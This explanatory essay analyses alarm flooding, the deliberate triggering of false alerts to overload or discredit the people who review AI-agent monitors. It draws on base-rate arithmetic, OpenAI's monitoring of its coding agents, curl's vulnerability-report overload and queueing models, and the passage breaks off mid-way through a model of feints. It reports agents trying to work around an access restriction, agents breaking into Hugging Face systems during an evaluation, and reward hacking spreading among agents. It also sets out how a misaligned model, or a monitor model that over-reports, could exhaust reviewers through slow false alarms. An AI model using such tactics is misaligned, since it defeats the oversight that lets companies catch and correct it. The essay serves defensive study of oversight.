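# Deliberate false alarms and the limits of AI oversight capacity

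## False alarms, missed events and how AI activity is monitored

AI agents are systems, usually large language models with access to software tools, that carry out tasks by running code, editing files or sending messages. No company can have a person watch every action its agents take, so companies use monitors. These are automated systems, often AI models themselves, that score an agent's activity and raise an alert when the score passes a threshold. People then review some of the alerts. Some are false alarms, raised by harmless activity, and reviewing them still takes up people's time. Alarm flooding means deliberately causing many false alarms, either to use up reviewers' time or to make them stop believing the monitor. An outside attacker might try this, and so might a misaligned model, one whose aims differ from those its developers intended. The damage a flood could do depends partly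 on how many alerts a monitor raises on an ordinary day and how many of those are false.

### The four outcomes of a warning

A warning system has two ways to be right and two ways to be wrong. If the event is present and the system warns of it, that is a hit; if the event is present and the system stays silent, a miss. A warning with no event behind it is a false alarm, and silence with no event is a correct silence. Three measures use these counts:

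- Probability of detection = hits ÷ (hits + misses). This is the share of real events that trigger an alert.
- False positive rate = false alarms ÷ (false alarms + correct silences). This is the share of harmless cases that trigger an alert.
- False alarm ratio = false alarms ÷ (false alarms + hits). This is the share of alerts that turn out to be false.

People often confuse the false positive rate with the false alarm ratio. Both divide the number of false alarms by something, but the false positive rate divides it by the number of harmless cases, and the false alarm ratio divides it by the total number of alarms. A security engineer can easily count harmless cases by running a detector over a batch of harmless records. Weather services tend to use the false alarm ratio because they can't count the times a tornado did not occur.

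The phrase "false alarm rate" can mean either the false positive rate or the false alarm ratio, and researchers also use it inconsistently. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, collected definitions of the phrase from papers on intrusion detection, the automated search for break-ins to computer systems. Some definitions divide false alarms by all harmless cases, and others divide them by all alarms. A few count missed attacks in the numerator, although a missed attack produces no alarm. One review article compared false alarm rates from several papers even though the papers had used different formulas. This confusion matters in practice because the same monitor can have a false positive rate of 1% and a false alarm ratio of 99% on the same day.

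### Why most alerts about rare events are false

Take a company whose agents carry out 100,000 actions a day, of which 10 are harmful. Its monitor has a probability of detection of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. On an average day the outcomes are:

| | Harmful actions | Harmless actions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 9 (hits) | 1,000 (false alarms) | 1,009 |
| No alert | 1 (miss) | 98,990 (correct silences) | 98,991 |
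| Total | 10 | 99,990 | 100,000 |

Reviewers receive about 1,009 alerts, and 9 of them are real. The false alarm ratio is about 99%.

The monitor is working properly here. After an alert, the chance that a given action is harmful rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 112. This roughly 90-fold increase makes the alert very informative, but harm is still unlikely because it was so rare to begin with. The share of all cases in which the event is really present, here 0.01%, is the base rate. Judging an alert by the monitor's accuracy while forgetting the base rate is the base-rate fallacy.

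If b is the base rate, d the probability of detection and f the false positive rate, then

False alarm ratio = f(1 − b) ÷ [f(1 − b) + d·b].

When b is tiny, the first term is much larger than the second, so improving d hardly lowers the ratio. A monitor that caught all 10 harmful actions would still have a false alarm ratio of 99%. Cutting the false positive rate helps, but slowly. At 0.1% the ratio is about 92%, and only at 0.01%, a hundredfold improvement, does it fall to about 53%. The ratio also depends on how common harmful actions are. If 1,000 of the day's actions were harmful instead of 10, the original monitor would have a false alarm ratio of about 52%. A high ratio is therefore poor evidence of a bad monitor unless one also knows how rare the event is.

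The standard treatment of this problem in computer security is Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). Axelsson used the example of a small office network with a few dozen users and a million log records a day. He assumed two attempted intrusions a day, each leaving traces in 10 records, and grouped the records into 100,000 events of 10 records each. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, it would raise about 100 false alarms a day, and only about 2% of its alarms would be real. Axelsson concluded that the false positive rate limits a detector's usefulness far more than the detection rate does.

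Axelsson also argued that a security officer who kept meeting false alarms would soon learn to ignore all of them, even with enough hours in the day to investigate each one. That is a claim about people, and it had much less behind it than the arithmetic. Nobody had run experiments on the point in computer security, as Axelsson acknowledged, so the paper leaned on research into operators of power stations, paper mills and large ships. From that research Axelsson judged that most operators would lose faith in a device once half its alarms were false. (The wording shows how slippery the terms are. Axelsson formally defines the "false alarm rate" as the false positive rate, but then writes of a 50% false alarm rate among 100 alarms, which can only be a false alarm ratio.)

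When harmful events are rare, the absence of an alert is much more reliable than an alert. In the example of 100,000 actions, an action that triggers no alert has only about a 1 in 99,000 chance of being harmful. But this is also due more to the base rate than to the monitor. If the monitor never raised an alert, the chance would still be just 1 in 10,000, even though it would miss all 10 harmful actions. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that acting on every signal is expensive because so many are false, but that ignoring the signals makes the detector useless.

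High traffic volume makes false alarms harder to manage. Erbacher considered an organisation that received 2.5 terabytes of network traffic a day, a figure from 2011, and a detector that wrongly flagged 0.37% of packets, the small units in which data crosses a network. The detector would produce about 443,000 false positives an hour. At 12 alerts per analyst per hour, the organisation would need some 37,000 analysts on every shift, far more than any security team has. Erbacher argued that detectors with error rates that researchers reported as low were nowhere near usable on raw packets.

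Erbacher noted that the problem eases when a detector treats a whole session, instead of each packet, as one case. Developers of AI agents have also moved toward judging longer sequences of activity, though for a different reason. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), from ChatGPT's developer OpenAI, describes agents whose individual steps each looked acceptable but together led to an outcome the company would not have approved. OpenAI therefore began to monitor the trajectory of such an agent, meaning the full sequence of its steps on a task.

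Suppose the 100,000 daily actions belong to 1,000 trajectories of 100 actions each, and the 10 harmful actions fall in 10 different trajectories. The base rate is then 1% instead of 0.01%. A monitor with the same 90% detection rate and 1% false positive rate would raise about 19 alerts a day, 9 of them real. However, the monitor might not be able to keep its false positive rate at 1% on records a hundred times as long, since a long record contains more things that might look suspicious. A reviewer would also have far more to read for each alert about a trajectory than for each alert about an action.

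### How OpenAI monitors its internal coding agents

Few companies have published figures on how many alerts their monitors raise. OpenAI published some in March 2026 for the coding agents its employees use. These agents are a sensitive case because they can access some of the company's systems and read the code behind its safeguards. The following account comes from IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026).

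When an employee's session with an agent ends, the monitor receives the full record of messages, tool calls, tool results and the agent's chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out as it works). OpenAI built the monitor on its own GPT-5.4 Thinking model. The monitor looks for behaviour that conflicts with what the user wanted or with the company's security and compliance rules, and assigns the record a category and a severity level within 30 minutes. Only records that look problematic go on to people, which OpenAI justifies partly on privacy grounds. Cases that need investigation go to members of two teams, Safety Oversight and Security Incident Response and Investigation.

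The review starts after the session ends, so a person learns of a harmful action only after the agent has taken it. OpenAI said a shorter delay would make the system more useful for security, and that it might eventually check actions before agents carry them out.

Reviewers can do much more with an alert than mark it true or false. In one case, an agent got an "Access is denied" error and tried several ways around the restriction before settling on an approach that respected it. OpenAI traced the behaviour to the wording of the standing instructions it had given the agent and rewrote them. Similar incidents became less frequent but did not stop.

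Over five months the system monitored tens of millions of trajectories. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, and no real conversation triggered the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for behaviour such as coherent scheming. That is roughly seven moderate alerts a day, or fewer than one for every 10,000 trajectories. By contrast, the monitor in the 100,000-action example flags about one action in 100.

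Many of the 1,000 alerts came from red-teaming, in which employees deliberately provoke bad behaviour to test the safeguards, so ordinary work produced fewer than seven a day. Nobody is known to have been flooding the monitor during those months. The figures show that a monitor covering a very large volume of agent activity can send people few serious alerts when no one is trying to increase the number.

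The alert figures do not show how accurate the monitor is. IT Brief UK does not report how many of the 1,000 alerts were false, so nobody outside OpenAI can work out the false alarm ratio. OpenAI itself said it could not yet measure the miss rate on real traffic with confidence. The monitor did flag every interaction that employees had separately reported, but employees report only what they happen to notice. A low alert count could mean that the agents behave well and the monitor is good, or that the monitor misses a great deal.

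The count also depends on the threshold the company sets for human attention. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, the safety report published with the model in September 2026, describes a trial on 54,218 past coding tasks from inside the company. Astra redid the last turn of each task in a simulation, and the monitor graded the result from 0 to 4. Level 3 is for behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking. Level 4 is for behaviour that is part of a broader misaligned plan.

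The monitor raised 34 flags at level 3 and none at level 4. It rated about 7,400 tasks (13.62%) at level 1 or 2, where the fault is often no worse than an overconfident claim of success. Those flags may be correct, but a team that read everything from level 1 up would have more than 200 times as many cases to review as one that read only level 3 and above.

Level 4 is an extreme case of the base-rate problem. OpenAI reports that it has only ever fired as a false positive or in synthetic tests of the monitor, so its false alarm ratio outside those tests is 100%. Even a very good monitor would have the same ratio if it had raised any false alarms and the event it watched for had not yet happened.

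### What limits each stage

In August 2026, OpenAI added more automated stages to this chain before a person becomes involved. The change came after agents in one of its cybersecurity evaluations broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, classifiers first inspect a model's internal activity at every token, the word or piece of a word that the model produces at each step. They pass possible concerns to automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions, whatever reasoning is available and the full sequence of events. OpenAI aims to produce an alert within 30 minutes. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, a top-priority alert pages the safety, security and research teams, according to Campus Technology's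 *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

Computing power limits every step up to that page. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the system adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers. That is expensive, but the cost grows roughly in step with the activity, and a company can meet it by buying or reassigning chips. Ten times as many agents need about ten times as much monitoring, but the quality of the monitoring need not fall.

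After an alert pages someone, a person has to decide whether it is false, whether to stop the work and what caused the problem. People are the limit at this stage, because adding chips does not increase the number of alerts a team can examine properly in a day. If the agents in the running example took a million actions a day instead of 100,000, with the same share harmful, reviewers would face about 10,090 alerts a day. The automated investigators are there partly to reduce the number of alerts that reach people. They can dismiss many false alarms using few resources, but if they dismiss a real event, no person will look at it and the whole chain will miss it.

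Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that under the August rules, the teams have 30 minutes after an alert arrives to establish that it is a false alarm. If they cannot, they must pause the training run or evaluation at once. Under the March arrangement, the session was already over when an alert reached a reviewer, so a slow response delayed nobody's work. Now a false alarm that takes more than 30 minutes to disprove interrupts training, and a shortage of reviewers should lead to idle training runs more than to undetected harm, at least for the highest-priority alerts.

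OpenAI now runs similar monitoring on the work Astra does for outside users, and the monitor can automatically pause or end a conversation when it detects a potentially severe problem. In some products, the user can then read an explanation, review what the agent did and decide whether to let it continue. Work that reaches Astra directly through OpenAI's programming interface stops instead. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warned customers before the release that the system would occasionally interrupt legitimate work, including long-running tasks with no obvious connection to security.

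## What deliberate alarm flooding is, and the argument that it works

Alarm flooding is the deliberate triggering of alerts to use up review capacity or discredit the monitor, whereas the interruptions that OpenAI warned its customers about are accidents. The alerts in a flood have to be plausible enough that a reviewer must look into each one before dismissing it. Most are likely to be false, because the safest way to trigger an alert is a feint, a harmless act done for that purpose, but a flood can also include true alerts.

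### How flooding differs from similar problems

Alarm flooding differs from alert fatigue, which is the decline in reviewers' care or response as alerts accumulate. Fatigue can result from a badly set threshold or a busy month as easily as from an attack, whereas flooding is a deliberate act by an adversary. Flooding can also succeed without any fatigue, because even a fresh and attentive team has limited time to review alerts.

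An adversary who evades a monitor keeps a harmful act's score below the threshold, so no alert appears. An adversary who floods the monitor lets the harmful act trigger an alert but surrounds it with false ones, so a person is less likely to act on it. Investigators can still find that alert a week later, even among 1,000 false ones, whereas an act that evaded the monitor leaves no alert to find.

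Flooding also differs from an ordinary denial-of-service attack, in which an attacker sends a computer more requests than it can handle. During an alarm flood, the computers may work perfectly and deliver every alert on time, but people don't have enough time to review them all.

According to *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025), most research on human oversight of AI has examined whether it works and neglected whether someone could attack it. The researchers, most of whom work at Germany's national cybersecurity agency, the Federal Office for Information Security, argue that adding human overseers gives attackers new targets: the AI system, the channel between the system and the overseers, and the overseers themselves. To do their job, overseers need to understand what the system is doing, be able to intervene, be in control of their own actions and have the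 right intentions. The paper lists 11 types of attack, from malware to bribery, and matches each to the requirements it undermines.

Parts of alarm flooding appear under two of the 11, but it is not listed separately. Under denial of service, Ditz and colleagues describe an attacker who overwhelms the computers and so cuts overseers off from the AI system. Under poisoning, which means tampering with the data a model learns from, they describe an attacker who makes the oversight software produce excessive notifications and requests for confirmation, which tire the overseers and make errors more likely. The proposed defences include filtering network traffic and hiring testers to simulate attacks, but none limits how many notifications a person has to handle. The paper is a conceptual analysis with no experiments, so it can't show how well exhausting overseers would work as an attack, but it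 does show that researchers at a national security agency take such an attack seriously.

False positives can also do harm when no person reviews the alerts. In *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2025, first released in 2024), Zhang, Xiong and Mao studied safeguards that refuse any request they classify as unsafe. They showed that an attacker who could tamper with users' requests could make one such safeguard, Llama Guard 3, block over 97% of those requests. This attack harms the users, who can't get their work done.

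The two attacks overlap when an alert can stop work, as it can under OpenAI's August rules. A flood of false alarms could then halt legitimate training as well as occupy reviewers.

### Three hard cases

An agent might break a minor rule only to trigger an alert. That alert is a hit if the monitor is supposed to warn of any breach of the rules, but a false alarm if it is supposed to warn only of serious harm.

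This choice can make the same warnings look very good or very bad. In November 2026 the maintainers of curl, a free program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices, received an automated email reporting 45 security vulnerabilities. It came from OSS Scanner, a service they had joined, which the AI company Anthropic uses to search open-source software for security flaws. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026), by curl's lead developer Daniel Stenberg, reports that the maintainers confirmed 5 of the vulnerabilities and judged another 36 to be ordinary bugs, 3 to be no fault at all and 1 to be completely wrong. The false alarm ratio was 89% if only vulnerabilities count as correct warnings and 9% if ordinary bugs count too, but the maintainers had to examine all 45 reports either way.

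A flood of minor breaches is still alarm flooding, since it has the same purpose as a flood of harmless acts and takes up at least as much of reviewers' time. It does less to discredit the monitor, because reviewers find a real breach each time. It is also riskier for the agent, because a company has more reason to restrict an agent that repeatedly breaks small rules than one that does odd but permitted things.

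A flood can also come from people who mean well. In 2025, curl received many reports, written by language models, of vulnerabilities that did not exist. Stenberg wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that many of the senders seemed to believe they were helping. Others presumably hoped for the cash rewards that curl paid at the time. Neither group was trying to exhaust the maintainers, so this was not alarm flooding. But maintainers can't tell a sender's motive from a report, and a deliberate flood of similar reports would have taken just as long to clear. The curl case is therefore good evidence of how much of maintainers' time a deliberate flood could take up.

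The hardest case is a surge of alerts that are all true. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on how cheating spreads among AI agents. The agents received programming problems with one faulty test that only rule-breaking code could pass. In one experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. When a shared record showed a teammate's cheat labeled "accepted", 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too.

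Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents each and let every agent see the code of six neighbours. In each network, one planted agent cheated in every round, 64 others always submitted honest work, and the behaviour of the remaining 191 was not fixed in advance. Where the honest agents posted no warnings, the share of these 191 who cheated rose from 11% (about 21 agents) in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% (about 57) three rounds later.

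Vaid measured cheating rather than alerts, but a monitor that caught every cheat would have sent reviewers nearly three times as many alerts by the last of those rounds, all of them correct. Handling each alert properly might not have prevented the next one. In a separate experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. The size of such a surge would depend heavily on the model. The network experiments used a single OpenAI model, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's tests.

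The surge was not alarm flooding, because these agents cheated to pass a test, not to overload the reviewers. It would have been alarm flooding if someone had planted the first cheat to overload them. True alerts can't discredit a monitor, but they use up as much review capacity as false ones, and perhaps more, because someone may have to repair the damage behind each one.

### The argument in four premises

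The case for thinking that alarm flooding would work rests on four premises:

1. Plausible false alerts cost less to cause than to clear.
2. Once alerts exceed review capacity, more alerts mean that reviewers miss more real events.
3. A record of false alarms weakens the response to the next alert.
4. The defender's ways of cutting the number of alerts let real events through.

If all four are true, anyone who can trigger plausible alerts can make a company less likely to stop a harmful act, without having to evade the company's monitor.

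Either overload (premise 2) or lost credibility (premise 3) could produce that result alone, so the argument needs only one of them. To overload reviewers, an adversary needs many alerts around the time of the harmful act, as in formal models of feints and limited attention. Discrediting a monitor instead takes a long history of false alarms, which might build up at only a few a day.

The other two premises rule out the defender's simplest responses. If clearing an alert took fewer resources than causing one, a company could clear them all. If it could reduce the number of alerts by raising the threshold or ignoring certain kinds, without missing real events, the adversary's effort would be wasted.

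### What an alert costs to cause and to clear

Suppose a team has H hours of review time a day, ordinary alerts take up U of those hours, and each extra alert takes t hours to clear. An adversary can fill the remaining time with (H − U) ÷ t extra alerts. For example, if ten reviewers have 80 hours a day in total and spend 60 of them on ordinary alerts, 20 hours remain. The adversary can fill those with 40 alerts that take half an hour each to clear, or 240 that take five minutes each.

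If each alert costs the adversary c, the whole flood costs c(H − U) ÷ t. The flood is worthwhile only if this is less than the value of whatever it would hide. A well-funded attacker could therefore spend more on each alert than the defender does and still gain overall, so the first premise is somewhat stronger than the argument needs. Cheap alerts matter because they let many more people afford flooding.

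False alarms in computer security have long been easy to cause. In 2001 Coretez Giovanni released Stick, a program that made network intrusion detectors raise large numbers of them, and a similar tool called Snot appeared the same year. Once such a program exists, each additional false alarm takes almost no effort. However, the developers of Snort, a popular open-source detector, soon enabled it to ignore the kind of traffic these tools produced. Defenders who find out how false alarms are produced can often filter them out automatically. Zhang and colleagues showed that false positives could be easy to cause in language-model safeguards too, although their attacker first needed a way to tamper with users' requests or with the model itself.

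The best evidence on how much time clearing takes comes from curl. *Death by a thousand slops* reports that in July 2025 the project's security team had seven members, and that each report occupied three or four of them for 30 minutes to three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 person-hours in total. Some members had only about three hours a week for curl, so a single bad report could use up all of that time. The project had been averaging about two reports a week, but eight arrived in the week before Stenberg wrote, which implies 12 to 96 person-hours of work. About 20% of the year's reports were AI-written junk, and only about 5% described genuine vulnerabilities.

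Some of that junk was entirely invented. In slides from a talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), Stenberg described a report about a function that did not exist, with a made-up debugging session and a made-up crash. Someone still had to check all this before closing the report, which probably took the sender a few minutes to write.

The evidence so far supports the first premise well, but later events complicate it. The curl project ended its cash rewards on February 1, 2026, and by April junk reports had stopped being a problem, according to Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). The share of reports that described confirmed vulnerabilities had recovered to 15% or 16%. But reports were arriving at about double the 2025 rate, almost all of them written with AI help, and the maintainers were worse off than before. By late May they were getting more than one a day, four to five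 times the 2024 rate, according to a passage by Stenberg quoted in Willison's *The pressure* (2026). Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*, recorded a stretch of about 10 a day in October. Even at the lowest 2025 estimate of 1.5 person-hours per report, 10 reports would take 15 person-hours a day.

The improvement in quality made each report take longer to handle, according to Stenberg's slides, which put the work at hours to days per issue. A sender can use AI to make a report more convincing with little extra effort, but the people who receive it then have more work to do. This probably holds for deliberate false alerts as well, since a reviewer can dismiss a crude one at a glance.

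Dismissing a convincing report also takes care. One of the 45 findings from OSS Scanner got a problem exactly backwards, and its recommended change would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about. The maintainers could not have saved time by accepting its advice. They also could not save time by discarding AI-written reports unread, because some of them describe real vulnerabilities, as Stenberg (2026) tells people who suggest this in *ignore the slop*.

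Sorting reports took much less work than resolving them. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg wrote that over 90% of submissions in recent years could quickly be judged to fall below the two highest severity levels. In October the project began sending these less severe reports to its public bug tracker, where anyone can help with them. Stenberg expected this to spread the work among more people but not to reduce the work per report.

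The project had also stopped accepting vulnerability reports for July 2026 so that its maintainers could rest. *What the bliss taught us* (2026) reports that they felt relief within days and that no emergency arose, although Stenberg could not yet tell whether attackers had benefited. The maintainers feared a flood of reports when they reopened, but Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] August 8, 2026* counted only seven in the first week, one of them a confirmed vulnerability. A company could not do the same with its AI monitor unless it also stopped the agents, because they would keep acting while nobody was reading the alerts.

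Curl's figures from 2025 are more relevant to AI monitoring than those from 2026, because most reports in 2025 were false, whereas in 2026 much of the maintainers' time went on real faults. An alert about an AI agent should also be quicker to clear than a vulnerability report, because it comes with a record of what the agent did and the reviewer does not have to reproduce a flaw in a large program. Erbacher's estimate of 12 alerts per analyst per hour allows five minutes for each, and OpenAI gives its teams 30 minutes to disprove a top-priority alert. Curl's upper figure of 12 person-hours is 144 times Erbacher's five minutes. In the example of the ten reviewers, a flood would take 240 alerts at five minutes each, but only 2 at 12 person-hours each.

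Automated investigators such as OpenAI's would presumably be best at dismissing crude alerts, leaving the more convincing ones to people. The first premise is well supported where strangers can submit reports for people to read. It is plausible for a company's monitoring of its own agents, but settling it would require data on how long alerts take to clear, and nobody appears to have published any.

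### An outside attacker

How hard it is to trigger an alert also depends on who is trying. For outsiders, the main difficulty is getting access. A monitor responds only to the activity it watches, so an outsider has to use the system or find some way to influence what its agents do. Anyone can open an account with a public AI service, but a company's internal coding agents are harder to reach.

Attention does little to deter outsiders, because they can abandon an account once it attracts suspicion. The curl project had this problem on HackerOne, the platform where it received reports. HackerOne lowers a user's reputation when a project rejects a report as not applicable, but *Death by a thousand slops* calls this mostly pointless against newcomers, who can create another account the following week. Stenberg thought bans were similarly ineffective.

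Outsiders usually can't see how long the queue of alerts is, so they can't tell when the reviewers have fallen behind, a difficulty insiders may not face. The curl project was unusual in announcing that its maintainers were overloaded. Ditz and colleagues suggest that criminals seeking a ransom and foreign governments attacking critical infrastructure might flood reviewers with false alarms. Both probably have the resources to stage many feints.

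### A misaligned model under monitoring

Nobody has documented a model deliberately causing false alerts to overload or discredit its monitor. The agents that set off OpenAI's monitor were mostly trying to finish a task or responding to employees who were testing the safeguards. The agents in Vaid's experiments were trying to pass a test. Ditz and colleagues expect that an AI system able to model how its overseers work may try to get around them, but they present this as a possible future scenario.

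Feints would cost a model no money. The main objection to them is that each alert draws attention to the model that caused it, so they would seem a poor way to avoid scrutiny. An outside attacker can discard an account, but every copy of a model has the same weights, so suspicion of one copy extends to the rest. The company can read the agent's full record, restrict its access or retrain it.

This objection is strong against a sudden flood. OpenAI's March figures come to about seven moderate alerts a day. To fill 20 spare hours of review time with alerts that take half an hour each, a model would have to cause 40 more, and a jump from 7 to 47 would prompt an investigation by itself. If a monitor already raised 1,000 false alarms a day, another 40 would hardly stand out but would add only 4% to the load.

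The objection is weaker against a slow accumulation of false alarms. A reviewer who finds that an alert was false is likely to blame the monitor if the agent did nothing wrong. The company may then raise the monitor's threshold or add a suppression rule, which hides future alerts of that kind. This sort of attention would help the model. The outcome depends largely on whether reviewers ask why an agent acted as it did or only mark the alert as false. OpenAI's reviewers did ask in the "Access is denied" case, and a team that routinely asks has a fair chance of noticing that an agent keeps doing odd things for no reason.

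A model might also let other agents set off the alarms. In Vaid's networks, a single planted cheater was enough to start cheating spreading among the agents, and by the last round a monitor could have flagged dozens of them, most of which had only copied their neighbours. Investigators could still use the order of events to trace where the cheating began, but they would have to look for it.

Slow flooding would be hard to coordinate. A false alarm in one session helps a misaligned model only if a harmful act follows in another, perhaps weeks later, so separate copies of the model would have to pursue the same plan, possibly without being able to communicate. OpenAI's monitor has raised no genuine alert at its highest level, which covers roughly this kind of behaviour. That is some evidence that current models do not do it, though not strong evidence, because nobody knows how much the monitor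 misses.

### A monitor that over-reports

A model that serves as the monitor could cause a flood much more easily, because it only has to give high scores to harmless records and needs no feints. The objection about attention has little force here, since reviewers look first at the agent the alert is about. If they do turn to the monitor, its scoring looks like excessive caution, which is a common and forgivable fault.

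Over-reporting does not require bad intentions. OSS Scanner is a useful comparison, although it examines code instead of agents' behaviour. Stenberg concluded that its reports were high quality but called ordinary bugs vulnerabilities far too often. Nothing suggests that this was deliberate, and nobody has documented a monitor that over-reported on purpose. But 45 such alerts from a misaligned monitor would look much the same to the company receiving them.

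A misaligned monitor could also help a misaligned agent by simply staying silent, but silence is more likely to expose the monitor. Companies test their monitors with staged misbehaviour, and a monitor that ignores it will fail. One that flags the staged misbehaviour along with a great deal of harmless activity will pass, unless the company also measures false positives. The possibility that a monitor would help an agent is worth taking seriously partly because OpenAI built the monitor for its coding agents on one of its own models. If a flaw in training gave both models the same aims, the monitor might have a reason to protect the agent.

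Over-reporting is easy to measure. A company can run the monitor on records that people have already judged harmless and count the alerts, which gives the false positive rate. It can also compare the monitor with a model from another developer on the same records. If one raises five times as many alerts as the other, the company has a reason to examine the one with more alerts, whether the cause is misalignment or a badly chosen threshold.

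## Review capacity and the effect of overload

The second premise is that once alerts exceed review capacity, more alerts cause reviewers to miss more real events. Governments have begun to treat this as a risk of AI agents in particular. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, lists oversight that saturates faster than people can intervene as one way that systems of many agents can fail. Overload could leave some alerts unreviewed or reviewed too late, and it could also make the reviews worse.

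### Alerts that nobody reviews in time

The monitor in the 100,000-action example raises 1,009 alerts a day, 9 of them real. If its reviewers can clear 250 a day, the backlog grows by 759 alerts a day. If they pick alerts at random, each alert has about a one in four chance of review, and reviewers see about two of the nine real ones. People therefore review only about 22% of all harmful actions, although the monitor detects 90%.

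Reviewers who always take the oldest alert skip nothing, but they fall further behind every day. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for governing AI output in fields where mistakes are very costly, uses the standard equation for such a backlog:

Backlog tomorrow = backlog today + new work − capacity (or zero, if that is negative).

Little's law, a basic result of queueing theory, gives the expected wait as the backlog divided by the number of alerts reviewers clear each day. After 30 days the backlog in the example is 22,770 alerts, so a new alert will wait about 91 days. A review after three months can help investigators work out what happened, but it comes too late to stop an agent.

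*Flow-by-Flow* proposes a cap on the work reviewers take on in each period. The cap protects the quality of each review because nobody has to hurry, but the backlog can still grow without limit. The growing backlog makes the overload visible to managers, who must then decide openly what to leave out. Without a cap, reviewers may start to skim, and nobody may notice.

An adversary gains little by flooding a team that is already this far behind. Another 1,009 false alerts a day would double the total and cut each alert's chance of review from 25% to 12%. A flood has a larger effect on a team that can normally review every alert. The ten reviewers in the earlier example can clear 160 half-hour alerts a day and normally receive 120. If an adversary adds 200 alerts in one day, each alert's chance of review that day falls to 50%. Lowering it to 10% would take 1,480 extra alerts.

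An adversary can fairly easily make discovery uncertain, but making it unlikely is much harder. An outsider with a disposable account might accept a 50% chance of discovery, but a misaligned model might not accept even 10%. These figures also assume that reviewers can't tell which alerts are real. If they can sort alerts even slightly better than chance, a harmful act is more likely to be reviewed than the figures suggest.

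A flood of false alarms continues to delay reviews after it ends. Two hundred extra alerts take 100 hours to clear, and the team has only 20 spare hours that day. At 20 spare hours a day, the remaining 80 hours of work take four more days. If the team reviews the oldest alerts first, an alert that arrives on the first of those days will wait about a day.

### Delays below full capacity

Waiting times rise sharply even before a team runs out of capacity. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, studied workplaces in which people check drafts written by AI, but the formula they used, known as the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula, applies to any single queue in which work arrives at random:

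Average wait = [ρ ÷ (1 − ρ)] × [(1 + c²) ÷ 2] × average time to clear one item.

Here ρ is the share of capacity in use, and c measures how much clearing times vary (their standard deviation divided by their mean). As ρ approaches 1, the first factor grows without limit.

Applying this to the ten reviewers means treating them as one team that clears a half-hour alert in three minutes, and setting c at 1. On an ordinary day they spend 60 of their 80 hours reviewing alerts, so ρ is 0.75 and the average wait is 9 minutes. If an adversary adds 32 alerts, or 16 hours of work, ρ rises to 0.95 and the average wait to 57 minutes. The team could still clear every alert, but it could no longer meet a 30-minute deadline, such as the one OpenAI set in August for disproving its top-priority alerts, unless it reviewed urgent alerts first.

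Hard alerts lengthen the queue more than easy ones that take the same total time. If the 16 extra hours came from two alerts of eight person-hours each, instead of 32 alerts of about half an hour, the formula would put the average wait at 2 hours and 21 minutes. This estimate overstates the effect for reviewers who work separately, because a hard alert would tie up only one of them. It is more accurate for a team like curl's, where several people worked on each report.

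### How hurry affects judgement

The calculations so far treat every review as equally good. Bartolucci and Vivo let the quality depend on how long it takes. If a reviewer spends r hours on a draft, the chance that an error survives is

p(r) = p∞ + (p₀ − p∞)e^(−κr),

where p₀ is the chance with no review, p∞ is the chance that remains however long the review lasts, and κ is the reviewer's skill. Each extra minute helps, but less than the one before.

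When the queue is long, each minute spent on one draft also delays all the others. Bartolucci and Vivo show that a reviewer who wants to keep the total cost down should then check only the riskier drafts and spend less time on each. Reviewers in their model skim because it is the sensible response to a long queue, not because they are tired or careless, so a company could not prevent skimming by telling its reviewers to concentrate. Missed errors also create more work later, often for the same people. A harmful action that reviewers miss could likewise cause an incident that takes them days to investigate.

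Whether a team under pressure should review every alert quickly or a few thoroughly depends on the shape of this curve. Suppose a half-hour review misses 14% of real events and the chance of a miss follows Bartolucci and Vivo's formula. Suppose also that events are always missed without a review and always caught by a long enough one. If the number of alerts doubles and the reviewers give each one 15 minutes, they miss 37% of real events. If they give half the alerts the full 30 minutes and ignore the rest, they miss 57%. Reviewing everything briefly is better here because the first few minutes of a review are the most useful.

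That may be true of alerts that a reviewer can judge at a glance. It is less likely when the reviewer has to read an agent's whole record to understand its purpose. A hurried review might then catch almost nothing, and it would be better to review fewer alerts.

### Huang and Zhu's model of feints

The second possibility, in which a hurried review is almost worthless, is the starting point of Huang and Zhu (2021), in *Combating Informational Denial-of-Service (IDoS) Attacks*. "Informational denial-of-service" is their name for alarm flooding that hides real attacks among feints. Their typical target is an operator in the control room of a nuclear power plant, where warnings appear on a screen throughout the shift. The model works as follows:

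1. Attacks arrive one after another at random intervals. Each is either a feint or a real attack, with fixed probabilities, and each triggers one alert.
2. The alert shows a category, such as the part of the system involved, but does not show whether the attack is real.
3. The operator inspects the alert and judges the attack to be a feint, real or unknown. Accuracy rises in steps with inspection time. In the worked example there is a single step. An operator with too little time never reaches a correct decision, whereas one with enough time correctly identifies every feint and 90% of real attacks.
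4. Whenever a new alert appears, the operator turns to it and abandons the previous one.

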